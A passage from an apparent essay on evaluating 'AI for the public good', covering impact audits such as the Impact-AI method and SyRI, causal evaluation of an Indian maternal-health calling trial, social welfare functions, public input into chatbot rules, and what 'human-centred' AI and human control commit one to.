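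| Group of goals | Targets AI could help | After weighting | Targets AI could hinder | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 67 (82%) | 77% | 31 (38%) | 25% |
| Economy | 42 (70%) | 55% | 20 (33%) | 23% |
| Environment | 25 (93%) | 85% | 8 (30%) | 12% |
| All | 134 (79%) | 71% | 59 (35%) | 23% |

The weighting removes a larger share of the harms than of the benefits. Vinuesa and colleagues think this may be partly because AI research tends to use quantitative methods, which favour positive findings. So the weighted figures are weak evidence that the harms are rare.

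The main objection to the mapping is that linking AI to a goal does not show that AI affects it. AI can find poor areas in satellite images, which counts as help with the target on extreme poverty, but this reduces poverty only if someone acts on the results. The counts also weight tiny and huge effects equally. Vinuesa and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence came from laboratories, small datasets and prototypes.

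In 2020, Vinuesa and colleagues found that AI could help with every target on poverty, clean water and clean energy. *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people*, a later systematic review, found no adopted use with a direct impact on any of those three goals, while 44% of the uses it identified concerned industry, innovation and infrastructure. Some relevant projects may not have been studied, but a project owner who cites the 2020 mapping of AI's potential as proof of impact is claiming far too much.

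Relevance to the goals can still serve as an entry test. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) explains that the Digital Public Goods Standard combines this test with tests for avoiding harm and following the law and good practice. The standard also requires openness, which is pass or fail under a related definition of open-source AI. An effective system would fail that openness test if its code were secret, and an open system could pass even if nobody benefited from it.

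### Why pair the public interest with sustainability?

Political theorists disagree about how to determine what is in the public interest. One answer is to add up what individuals want, or to take a vote, but a majority can vote for something that ruins a minority. Another is to apply a moral standard that doesn't depend on what people want, but this leaves open who sets the standard. The philosopher Virginia Held argued that a community has to judge rival claims case by case, so it needs a political system for doing so. Barry Bozeman, a scholar of public policy, combined an ideal, the long-run survival and well-being of the community, with a process of "using open minds and sound, fair procedures" to get closer to it.

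In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) build on this tradition with the Impact-AI-method, a way to audit AI projects already in use. They developed it at HIIG with Greenpeace and Economy for the Common Good, an organisation that audits companies' contribution to society. Following the political scientist Helmut Weidner, they pair the public interest with sustainability because each makes up for a weakness in the other. The public interest usually concerns a particular community at a particular time. Sustainability extends to the whole world and to future generations, but offers little help when its own aims conflict.

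Suppose a fishing town holds a fair debate and decides to buy AI that locates shoals of fish. The townspeople earn more for ten years, but then the fish run out, both for them and for the next town along the coast. Now suppose a distant ministry protects the fish by using AI to track every boat, without consulting anyone who fishes. The fish recover, but the ministry has never had to justify the surveillance or explain why one town bears most of the burden. To catch both problems, an auditor would have to assess both how the decision was made and whether its results are sustainable.

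Züger and colleagues use five criteria from earlier work to judge whether an AI project serves the public interest. The table shows how they apply to SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to flag possible benefit and tax fraud by combining data from many agencies. A court in The Hague stopped the system in February 2020 because it violated the right to private life.

| Criterion | What the project's owners should be able to show | SyRI |
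|---|---|---|
| Public justification | Why AI serves a public interest here and does better than the alternatives | Catching fraud was an accepted aim, but there was little evidence that SyRI did it |
| Equity | The system promotes equality and doesn't discriminate | The authorities used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods |
| Deliberation and participation | Affected people can influence the design and running of the system | Parliament approved it after little debate, and citizens had no part in the design |
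| Technical safeguards | Good data, accuracy, privacy and security | The Dutch privacy regulator had raised serious concerns |
| Openness for validation | Outsiders can check that the system works as intended | The government kept the details secret |

The government chose secrecy so that fraudsters couldn't game the system. Openness can make manipulation easier, and Floridi and colleagues list manipulation among their seven factors. In one of their examples, police managers get a warning about any officer who has used force too often in the past 90 days, and an officer who knows the rule can be careful until the count drops. But openness for validation doesn't always require publishing how a system works. Independent auditors could test a fraud detector in confidence and publish its error rates for each neighbourhood.

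The criteria also need interpretation. *Reconciling Governmental Use of Online Targeting With Democracy* (2023) applies them to governments that aim online messages at selected citizens, and interprets the privacy safeguard to include informed consent from everyone whose data the government uses. Requiring consent is reasonable for advertising, but a fraud detection system that required it would find very few fraudsters, because they could refuse.

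### How the audit works

The auditors first talk to the project's owners, collect documents on its funding and technology, and interview independent experts in its field. They then hold at least four interviews, two with the person who runs the organisational side, about the project's decision-making and sustainability, and two with the technical lead, about how the system works and what resources it uses. The interview guides contain 218 questions on 68 topics, and the auditors adapt a few of them to each project. They ask, for example, whether the team considered options without an algorithm, and how affected people took part in the decision to use AI. Where it seems necessary, they also interview users or other affected people.

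One important topic is the project's theory of change, an account of how its activities are supposed to lead to the intended result. The first project with a published assessment is Full Fact AI, a British fact-checking charity's software for finding claims in the media that may be worth checking. A plausible theory of change is that the software finds important claims sooner, so journalists check more of them, so more people see a correction, so fewer people believe something false. Each step could fail. For instance, journalists might already know about the important claims, or the corrections might reach only people who never believed the claims. Once the steps are written down, an evaluator can see where to look for evidence.

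After the interviews, the researchers sort the transcripts and documents by topic and answer 32 assessment questions, one for each criterion in their catalogue. They rate each answer on a five-step traffic-light scale from green to red.

| Part of the catalogue | Criteria | Example of what the auditors judge |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 7 | Whether there is convincing evidence that the project achieved its intended outcomes |
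| Transparency and participation | 4 | Whether outsiders can validate the project |
| Model and data | 4 | Whether the data suit the task |
| Social sustainability | 10 | Whether people choose freely to use the system |
| Environmental sustainability | 4 | Whether the team has sufficiently considered energy use and emissions |
| Economic sustainability | 3 | Whether there are efforts to keep the project going |

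Only one of the 32 criteria directly concerns evidence that the project achieved its goals, so a well-run project that has no effect could still get green on most of the others. The environmental criteria are mostly about whether the team has considered its impact, so a team that thought hard about its emissions and still produced a lot of them might do well. Züger and colleagues say they prioritize the environment over social and economic goals, but the catalogue has more than twice as many social criteria as environmental ones and no rule for putting the environment first when goals conflict.

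The open questions have an advantage over the mostly yes-or-no indicators of SCAIS, the sustainability framework the team drew on, because an interviewer can ask what a "yes" means in practice. But most of the answers come from people who run the project and would like it to look good. Documents and outside experts provide some check on those answers. Interviews with affected people would provide a better one, but they are optional.

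### Can the ratings be compared?

By January 2026 the team had completed two audits, after a trial run on a project at its own institute. In *The image of AI as a tool is far too simple*, Züger told Döbereiner that the audits examined established non-governmental organisations, one fighting disinformation and the other helping people to form political opinions. Although both projects aimed to support democracy, each needed some questions of its own. Züger and colleagues argue that the results are still comparable because most of the questions and all the criteria stay the same.

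That is only partly convincing, because two auditors using the same criterion can disagree about what counts as "convincing evidence". One might accept praise from users, while the other wants a controlled trial. The team plans to describe the best and worst case for each rating, which would help. It could also have two groups of auditors rate the same transcripts separately and publish how often they agree. Until then, a difference of one colour between two projects is only weak evidence that one serves the public interest better.

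The method has also changed since January. According to HIIG's *Impact AI*, it now has seven steps and 25 criteria, so the researchers would have to rate the early cases again before comparing them with later ones. They plan 15 cases between 2025 and 2029. Projects apply or agree to take part, and owners who expect a bad result are less likely to do so, so even 15 good results would be weak evidence about "AI for good" in general.

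Züger and colleagues want to give project owners advice and the public something to debate. They don't label or certify projects as being in the public interest. Comparability matters much less for advice and debate than it would for certification. Full Fact, for example, can act on a recommendation without knowing how it ranks against a project that monitors peat bogs.

### Did the project cause the benefit?

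Project owners often report activity or reach because these are easy to count. Full Fact says its software saved staff time by finding the relevant part of a two-hour podcast that had spread misinformation about vaccines. Its *How we use AI in our editorial work* adds that more than 45 organisations in 30 countries have used the software. Both facts are encouraging, but neither shows whether anyone ended up better informed.

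To show that a project caused a benefit, an evaluator needs a baseline (how things stood before), a comparison with similar people or places that didn't get the project, and a version without AI that costs about the same. Evaluators often leave out the last of these, and may then credit the AI with a benefit that extra staff or money would have achieved anyway.

A project in India shows how to do this. ARMMAN, a non-profit, sends free automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers, many of whom stop listening. Its health workers can phone mothers to encourage them to continue, but there are too many to phone them all. Researchers from Google and several universities built software to predict which mothers would respond best to a call. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Aditya Mate, Lovish Madaan and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which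 researchers randomly divided 23,003 mothers into three groups of equal size and measured how far listening fell from its starting level over seven weeks.

| Group | Who received a call | Fall in listening (no calls = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No calls | Nobody | 100 |
| Calls without AI | Mothers in order of enrolment | 95 |
| Calls with AI | Mothers whom the software expected to respond best | 68 |

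The AI-guided calls reduced the fall in listening by 32% compared with making no calls. Calls in order of enrolment reduced it by only 5%, so most of the improvement seems to come from choosing the right mothers to call. If the calls without AI had achieved 30%, the project would have looked just as successful compared with the group that got no calls, even though the software would have added almost nothing.

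The evidence for the software itself is weaker than the evidence for AI-guided calls as a whole. If AI-guided calls were no better than no calls, a difference as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The figure is about 10% when AI-guided calls are compared with calls made in order of enrolment.

Listening is also only an early step in the theory of change, since the messages are meant to make mothers and babies healthier. A follow-up study, *Beyond Listenership* (2025), reports that the AI-guided calls also led more mothers to take iron or calcium supplements after giving birth. Taking supplements is closer to the goal of better health, but it does not show that there were fewer illnesses or deaths.

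Even a perfect trial would not answer all of the auditors' questions. Software that selects the mothers expected to respond best may pass over those who are hardest to help, and an average for the whole group would hide this. The trial also can't show whether the mothers had any say in the system. A project that claims to serve the public interest therefore needs both an audit and a trial.

Small organisations often can't afford a trial with 23,000 people, but cheaper designs exist. Full Fact could give new customers its software in random order over a year, and compare how quickly customers who have it and those still waiting check the same kinds of claim. With a few dozen newsrooms, the study would detect only a large effect, but that would probably satisfy a customer deciding whether to pay for a licence.

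### Who says that the aim is good?

Critics object that "good" must be defined before it can be measured. Ben Green, then a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Harvard, argued in *"Good" Isn't Good Enough* (2019) that computer scientists often treat it as obvious that a project is good, although people disagree deeply about, for example, whether better-targeted policing is good for a neighbourhood. *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, finds three loose and overlapping uses of "public interest AI": giving public institutions the means to build their own systems, using AI to "solve" social problems such as those in the development goals, and making existing systems less biased. An organisation could do any of these without asking whether the people concerned want the system.

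Companies can also use a vague term for advertising. In *Interview with Ulrike Klinger and Philipp Hacker* (Züger, 2024), the two researchers warn of this because companies' need for profit often conflicts with the public interest. HIIG accepts applications from companies as well as non-profits, provided they publicly claim to serve society or sustainability. This seems sensible, since a company's advertising claim needs checking at least as much as a charity's claim.

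Züger and colleagues reply that the public interest has no universal definition and doesn't need one. Courts and governments have long worked with the idea, and the community concerned can settle what it means in each case through a fair procedure. This is a good answer to the charge of vagueness, because "justice" is also vague and people still use it. But the answer relies heavily on a fair procedure, which the audit doesn't provide. Auditors can check whether the owners consulted people, but researchers choose the colour ratings. A council of eleven experts from universities, civil society and industry advises the researchers, and the people a project affects may have very different views.

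A fair procedure also can't settle whether a project works. In the SyRI case, the government and its opponents agreed that catching fraud was good but disagreed about almost everything else. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that people need ways to challenge decisions collectively, outside votes and deliberation. The SyRI case supports this argument, since both houses of parliament had approved the system and only a lawsuit by civil society groups stopped it.

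## Whose good counts, and how should conflicting claims be weighed?

The Dutch government hoped that SyRI would save taxpayers money, but the people investigated lived mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Most AI systems help some people more than others, and some leave people worse off. Anyone who calls such a system good for society, or for humanity, has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

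### Two systems and four ways to rank them

Suppose a country is choosing between two AI systems for its public services. Three groups of equal size would use the chosen system, and researchers have somehow measured how well off each group would end up. With system A, the groups would score 10, 10 and 1. With system B, they would score 6, 6 and 5.

A social welfare function is a rule that combines the welfare of many people into one ranking of outcomes. Adler (2024), in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, sets out the main types. If w₁ to w_N are the well-being scores of N people, the utilitarian rule adds them up:

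W = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N

The maximin rule looks only at whoever is worst off:

W = min(w₁, w₂, …, w_N)

(Adler discusses a refined version, leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, and so on.) A prioritarian rule adds up scores after transforming each one:

W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N)

The function g always rises but gets flatter, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. If g is the square root, for example, going from 1 to 2 raises it by 0.41, while going from 9 to 10 raises it by only 0.16. Logarithms give even more weight to the worse off.

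| Rule | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 21 | 17 | A |
| Maximin | 1 | 5 | B |
| Prioritarian, square roots | 7.32 | 7.14 | A |
| Prioritarian, natural logarithms | 4.61 | 5.19 | B |

The makers of A and B could each truthfully advertise their system as the one that benefits humanity more, because the ranking depends on which rule is chosen. "Giving priority to the worst off" doesn't settle it either, since the two prioritarian rules give different rankings.

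Small measurement errors can also change the result. If the third group would score 0.6 with system A instead of 1, the square-root rule would favour B. The rules assume that a point represents the same amount of well-being for everyone, and Adler shows that their rankings become arbitrary without some way to compare well-being between people. Suppose people in the third group avoid extreme answers in surveys, so that one of their points represents as much well-being as *c* points in the other groups. The corrected totals are 20 + *c* for A and 12 + 5*c* for B, so even a utilitarian should choose B if *c* is more than 2.

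### The case for each rule

Utilitarians treat people as equals in one sense, by giving a one-point gain the same importance whoever receives it. They also have a strong argument about risk. Suppose a government can afford either an excellent system for one of two towns, chosen by coin toss, or a weaker system for both. With the toss, one town would score 80 and the other 20, so each can expect 50 on average. With the weaker system, both would score 49 for certain. Utilitarians approve of the toss, which gives everyone better prospects. Prioritarians who add the square roots of the scores and judge by final outcomes would choose the weaker system (14.0 to 13.4), even though this goes against everyone's interests before the toss. Adler, a prioritarian, finds this acceptable. The government knows that one town will lose, and that its people would have preferred the weaker system if they had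 known how the coin would land.

The best argument for maximin starts with the members of the third group, who could ask why they should live at 1 so that others can have 10 instead of 6. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would have in it. According to Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2024* (2024), the core of his case is that they would compare the worst life under each set of rules and choose the set whose worst life is best. The economist John Harsanyi thought rational people would instead choose the rules with the highest expected outcome. Someone with an equal chance of joining each group can expect 7 from system A and 5.7 from system B, so they would choose A. *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) argues that maximin leads to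 absurd decisions.

Rawls had anticipated part of this. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974), he defends maximin only as a standard of fairness, which he separates from the much less plausible rule of always preparing for the worst. Extreme cases remain a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes a pill that could either cure a large group of a serious chronic illness or keep one slightly worse-off person's headaches from getting a little worse. Under leximin, the pill goes to the person with headaches, however large the group is. Rawls also meant his principle for a society's main institutions, so using it to judge a single AI product goes further than he did. Scholars disagree about whether private companies are among those institutions, as *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* points out.

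Prioritarians can take the worst off seriously without ignoring everyone else. Derek Parfit, who made the view well known in 1991, compared it to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and would even if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, helping badly off people matters more because of how badly off they are, whatever others have. Prioritarians therefore see nothing good in closing the gap between groups by making a system worse for the majority, whereas people who value equality for its own sake are in the awkward position of having to call that an improvement in one respect.

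Their difficulty is choosing g. Parfit borrowed an example in which a family can move to a city, where a sick child would get treatment, or to a suburb that a healthy child would enjoy more. In the city, the healthy child would score 20 and the sick child 10. In the suburb, they would score 25 and 9. Many people feel that the family should choose the city, but square roots and logarithms both rank the suburb higher. The function g(w) = −1/w, which gives far more weight to the worse off, puts the city narrowly ahead. Nobody has found a function that everyone accepts, and the choice is an ethical one.

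Many AI requirements use a simpler rule, a minimum threshold. For example, "every group must score at least 5" passes system B and fails system A. This is close to sufficientism, the philosophical view that gives absolute priority to people below some level. A threshold is easy to audit, but the result depends mostly on the level chosen. At a threshold of 6, both systems fail, and the requirement gives no guidance on which is better.

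### What people choose behind the veil

Rawls and Harsanyi made different predictions about what people would choose. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested these predictions with a simple game. Across five studies, 2,508 participants each joined a group of four whose members harvested trees for a small bonus, some in fields with many more trees than others. Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help with the harvest. The assistant could either collect as many trees as possible, which helped people in rich fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players, which helped people in poor ones. Roughly half of the participants chose before they knew which field they would get.

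In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to help the disadvantaged, with odds 2.2 to 9.3 times those of people who knew their position. In the second study, the researchers moved some people who had gained from choosing to help the disadvantaged to a rich field, where the same principle would cost them money. Of those who had first chosen behind the veil, 66% chose the principle again, compared with 30% of those who had known their position.

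Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil of ignorance makes people think about fairness. Whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice predicted that choice far better than their attitude to risk or their politics did. But they gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice made for another reason. In one study, the researchers told participants that the other three players were bots. It is unclear what fairness to a bot would mean, but people behind the veil still tended to help the disadvantaged bots.

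The wording also seems to matter. When the researchers called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results, the veil had no significant effect on people's choices. The game also offered only two options, neither of them the mixed rule that many people preferred in earlier experiments on sharing income, which guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total. The results therefore favour Rawls over Harsanyi on what people choose in this setting, but they don't show that people want maximin for AI in general. The choices also didn't govern any real AI product.

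### Asking the public to write the rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to write rules for a chatbot and then trained it on them. The method builds on Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to judge answers by a written list of principles, its "constitution". *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and proposals they considered irrelevant.

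The researchers wanted to prevent a majority from overriding the minority. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different opinions, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second group that agreed. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed, about three-quarters of all participants would support the statement, but its score would be only 0.38. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was about 0.72, equivalent to about 85% agreement in each group.

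About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used. The two did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Its answers matched the political opinions of both liberal and conservative Americans slightly less well, probably because it declined to take sides more often. Participants may have wanted this, since they had asked for impartiality.

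So the public's input changed a research model, though it is less clear how closely the model followed that input. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had still not investigated how closely such models follow each principle. The effect on Anthropic's products was small. The company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for Claude 3, released in March 2024.

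Two years later, OpenAI ran a broader exercise, *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 sensitive prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model that applied the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the rules match people's views, because the model had also learned from data about people's preferences.

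OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant. It also weighed risks that nobody could judge from a single answer, such as mass political persuasion. That is a fair reason to reject a popular proposal, but it means that participants only advised the company on its decisions.

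### The voting rule inside a chatbot

Developers also collect people's preferences in ordinary training, though few of those people realise that their choices work like votes. People pick the better of two answers, and developers use millions of these choices to train a model that scores answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with ideal data the standard method ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is how often people would prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

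The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable, but it has a serious weakness, which is that adding a near-copy of a losing answer can make that answer win. Suppose 60% of people prefer a frank answer to a cautious one, and 40% prefer the cautious one, so the frank answer wins. Then someone adds a clumsy paraphrase of the cautious answer. Everyone likes it less than the original, but the 40% still prefer it to the frank answer. The frank answer wins 60% of its comparisons, while the cautious one wins 40% against the frank answer and 100% against the paraphrase, an average of 70%. The cautious answer now comes first although nobody has changed their mind. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this could easily happen in practice.

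Simple comparisons also can't support a maximin or prioritarian rule. If people split evenly between two answers, they may all be nearly indifferent, or each half may strongly prefer its answer. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can be enough to tell these cases apart. Developers could then choose their social welfare function openly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) illustrates the consequences of such choices with people's real preferences about kidney allocation and charitable food.

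People can only choose from the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples that matched each country's population. Participants chose between answers that expressed different values, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone who is grieving. Opinions varied widely within every country. The 21 language models tested nearly always gave secular answers that stressed self-expression, at least in English, and these fitted the preferences of only 41% of people. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

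The team, mostly at Meta, used this method to collect and publish 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. Other developers can train on them, but they still have to decide whether a chatbot should give everyone the most popular answer, give everyone a compromise, or vary its answer by user.

### Objections to public participation

Critics often dismiss such exercises as token participation because a company chooses the questions and can ignore the answers, and they are partly right. Huang and colleagues removed the statement that AI should report illegal activity because a chatbot couldn't do so. By 2026 many AI agents could email the police, so the question would no longer be hypothetical. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules. An exercise that changes only a few rules is still better than none if the company publishes what people asked for and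 explains each refusal.

A second problem is who takes part. The American exercise excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, and OpenAI's participants all had to read English. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, roughly eight times the country's share of the world's population (around 4%). The other 18 countries averaged fewer than 40 participants, too few to measure a country's opinion to within 15 percentage points. Paying for larger and more carefully chosen samples would help, as Zhang and colleagues showed.

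Using AI to simulate people who were left out would not reliably represent their views. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared real survey results with the answers of six models playing 640 invented citizens. Every model was wrong by at least 21 percentage points on average, and GPT-6-sol did no better than the much older GPT-4.1-mini. No model correctly predicted the direction of differences between demographic groups in most comparisons.

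Majorities can also override minorities. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly answers this by requiring support from both opinion groups, but it doesn't protect people who are a small minority in both. Suppose 5% of the people in each group are disabled and all of them oppose a statement that everyone else supports. The statement scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and easily gets into the constitution. A better safeguard is to make basic rights exempt from any vote, as many countries do, although someone still has to decide which rights those are.

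The last objection is that people in rich countries wrote most of the principles. When Anna Jobin and two colleagues reviewed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in 2019, more than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country had produced its own. Almost every government has since adopted UNESCO's Recommendation, so critics can no longer dismiss the principles as purely Western, although governments can endorse a text whose basic concepts others chose. A principle's origin doesn't make it wrong, and the best way to find out what the existing principles are missing is to work out an alternative.

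### An alternative: ubuntu

Ubuntu is an ethical tradition from southern Africa, often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz developed it into a theory of right action: roughly, people should honour relationships in which they share a way of life and care about each other's good. In 2020, the computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi applied ubuntu to AI, arguing that designers tend to think of a person as an isolated, rational individual and so overlook the harm AI does to communities.

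Ubuntu, as Metz interprets it, differs from all the social welfare functions above because it values relationships in themselves. Suppose two versions of system B both leave the three groups at 6, 6 and 5. In one version, neighbours run the service together and help each other use it. In the other, each person deals alone with a company's app. Every welfarist rule ranks the two equally, because everyone's well-being is the same. Someone who follows Metz would prefer the first. A welfarist could reply that good relationships make people better off, so the scores must be incomplete. That is often true, but Metz would value the relationship even if it added nothing to anyone's score.

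This can lead to a different requirement. For the job centre's chatbot, the criterion could be whether it strengthens relationships of mutual help. The centre might have to offer every user a place in a local group of job seekers, and the indicator could be the share of users who say, three months later, that they know someone they could ask for help. The threshold could be that this share is no lower than among similar people who see a human adviser. A chatbot that gave perfect answers in six languages but left its users more isolated would have met all the earlier requirements.

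Critics worry that an ethic of harmony puts pressure on people who don't fit in, such as a gay teenager in a conservative village. Metz replies that caring about others' good is half of the ideal, so a community that shuns the teenager fails by its own standard. This reply works for clear cases of cruelty but is less convincing when relatives sincerely believe that conforming would be good for the teenager. In that case, an AI system that deferred to the family would do harm. Individual rights seem necessary alongside ubuntu, and Mhlambi presents ubuntu as a framework for human rights. People in southern Africa also disagree about what ubuntu requires, so a developer who consulted one philosopher would not learn the range of views across the continent.

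### When two principles conflict

Even people who agree on whose good counts may hold principles that conflict. In the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, the researchers left such conflicts to the model, an approach they acknowledge isn't good enough in practice. In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) argue that the principles don't determine the right balance, and that guidance should specify which principle comes first in a concrete case.

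Wider access can conflict with lower energy use. In an example with invented figures, a health ministry expects 10 million questions a day and can use either of two models. The small one uses 0.25 watt-hours per question and gives a usable answer 85% of the time, failing mostly in less common languages. The large one uses 1 watt-hour per question and gives a usable answer 97% of the time. The large model would provide 1.2 million more usable answers a day but use an extra 7.5 MWh of electricity. At 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, that adds 3 tonnes of emissions a day, or 2.5 grams per extra answer.

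The ministry could settle this with a fixed order of priority. If the environment comes first, it must choose the small model, and if access comes first, it must choose the large one, even if that model used a thousand times as much energy to help one more person. Fixed priorities share leximin's fault, because a tiny gain for the higher priority outweighs any loss to the lower one. But everyone knows in advance what the ministry will do, and no official can argue the rule away. OpenAI's "chain of command" is a real example. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* explains that the company's rules override developers' instructions, which set the limits for users' instructions. This order makes behaviour more predictable, but it does not resolve conflicts between two of the company's own rules.

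With an explicit trade-off, the ministry states how much of one good it would give up for another. If it values the damage from a tonne of CO2 at $200, the extra emissions cost $600 a day, or a twentieth of a cent per extra usable answer. The large model is clearly worth it on that basis. Because the $200 is stated openly, critics can argue for a different figure, though it would have to be enormous to change this decision. But a single total can hide who gains and who loses. The benefits go to speakers of less common languages in one country, while the climate damage falls on people everywhere, many of them not yet born.

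Officials who judge case by case can ask whether the people whom the small model fails could phone a nurse instead, or whether the nearest clinic is a day's journey away. They might also notice that using both models would be better, an option that a rule for choosing one would exclude. If the ministry used the large model only for languages in which the small one does badly, about 15% of questions, it would get nearly all the extra answers for about 1.1 MWh a day instead of 7.5.

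Taddeo and colleagues warned that officials who judge case by case may choose whatever is convenient. A written record of each decision and its reasons would help an auditor detect this by checking whether the ministry treated similar cases alike.

The ministry could combine these methods by setting a few fixed limits, such as a cap on total emissions and a minimum quality of answers in every official language, and making explicit trade-offs within them. It would then need case-by-case judgement mainly when no option met all the limits. For example, if the cap was too low to allow the minimum quality in every language, the ministry would have to decide whether to raise the cap, lower the minimum or spend more on human nurses, and explain its choice to the people who would be worse off.

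## What does "human-centred" commit one to?

The health ministry would probably describe its service as human-centred whichever model it picked. Some people use the term for AI that makes human lives better, some for AI that respects human rights and dignity, and some for AI that stays under human control. Most organisations want all of these, but they rarely explain what should happen when a system improves people's lives by taking decisions away from them.

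### When AI decides better than people

Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 disability claims a year (the figures are invented). Officials working alone get 1,200 of them wrong, and an AI system working alone gets 400 wrong. When the office lets officials overrule the AI, they change 800 decisions, correcting 200 of the AI's mistakes but turning 600 correct decisions into wrong ones. That leaves 400 − 200 + 600 = 800 mistakes, twice as many as the AI makes alone.

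| Meaning of "human-centred" | What an evaluator would measure | Verdict on letting the AI decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Claimants' income and health, compared with similar people whose claims officials decided | Best, because it makes the fewest mistakes |
| Rights and dignity | Whether every refused claimant gets reasons and a fair hearing | Acceptable only if refused claimants can put their case to a person |
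| Control | Whether people can understand, overrule and stop the system | Unacceptable unless people can take the decisions back |

Under nearly any theory of well-being, fewer mistakes would be an improvement. But benefits to other people don't cancel a violation of one person's rights. If the software refuses a claimant without giving reasons, that person has a complaint even if the software is right about almost everyone. The office could still let the software decide, and meet that complaint by giving anyone it refuses a hearing with an official.

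An evaluator assessing control also has to ask who holds it. Letting officials overrule the AI gives them power, but claimants have no more say than before.

One can defend control as insurance. Letting officials overrule the AI causes 400 extra mistakes a year. If a faulty update might cause 5,000 mistakes before anyone noticed, and officials who read every case would prevent them, the arrangement prevents more mistakes than it causes, on average, when the chance of such a fault is above 8% a year (400 ÷ 5,000). This argument gets weaker as evidence builds up that the system is reliable. People who think that having a say is valuable in itself can accept that evidence and still want officials to decide, but they should admit that some claimants will get wrong decisions as a result.

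The office might get most of the protection at lower cost. Officials could decide 20 randomly chosen claims a week themselves, compare their decisions with the AI's, and have the power to switch the system off. They would probably notice a serious fault within a week or two, and they would stay in practice at deciding claims.

### The design tradition

The American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman did much to popularise the term "human-centred AI". He rejected the common assumption that more automation means less human control. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer chooses the picture and can take over the settings. The equivalent in the benefits office would be software that gathers the medical records and drafts a decision for an official to accept or change. This is good design when the official improves the decision, but it doesn't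 remove the conflict in the example, where the officials' changes made the results worse.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, a recent survey of this tradition, Xu (2026) combines all three meanings. He wants to judge AI by whether it enhances human performance, safeguards human dignity and strengthens benefits to society, and he insists that people keep "ultimate authority" over it. Researchers disagree about whether AI should remain a tool or can become a teammate. Critics of the teammate idea, including Shneiderman, fear that it will weaken human oversight. Xu's compromise is that an AI system can be both tool and collaborator as long as people lead.

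Xu can combine the three meanings easily because he assumes that, for the foreseeable future, AI will need human involvement to get good results in many complex or unfamiliar situations. If so, human control and human welfare mostly go together. The assumption was safer when AI was weaker, and it has to be checked separately for each kind of decision. Where it fails, a designer who wants people to make the final decision needs another reason, such as insurance or the value of having a say.

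Some evidence suggests that people want a say. Researchers at the Stanford SALT Lab surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The workers wanted an equal partnership with the agents for many tasks, and generally preferred higher levels of human agency. But the survey recorded what workers want for their own jobs, and a claimant may feel differently about an official's wish to stay involved.

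### Declarations that put control first

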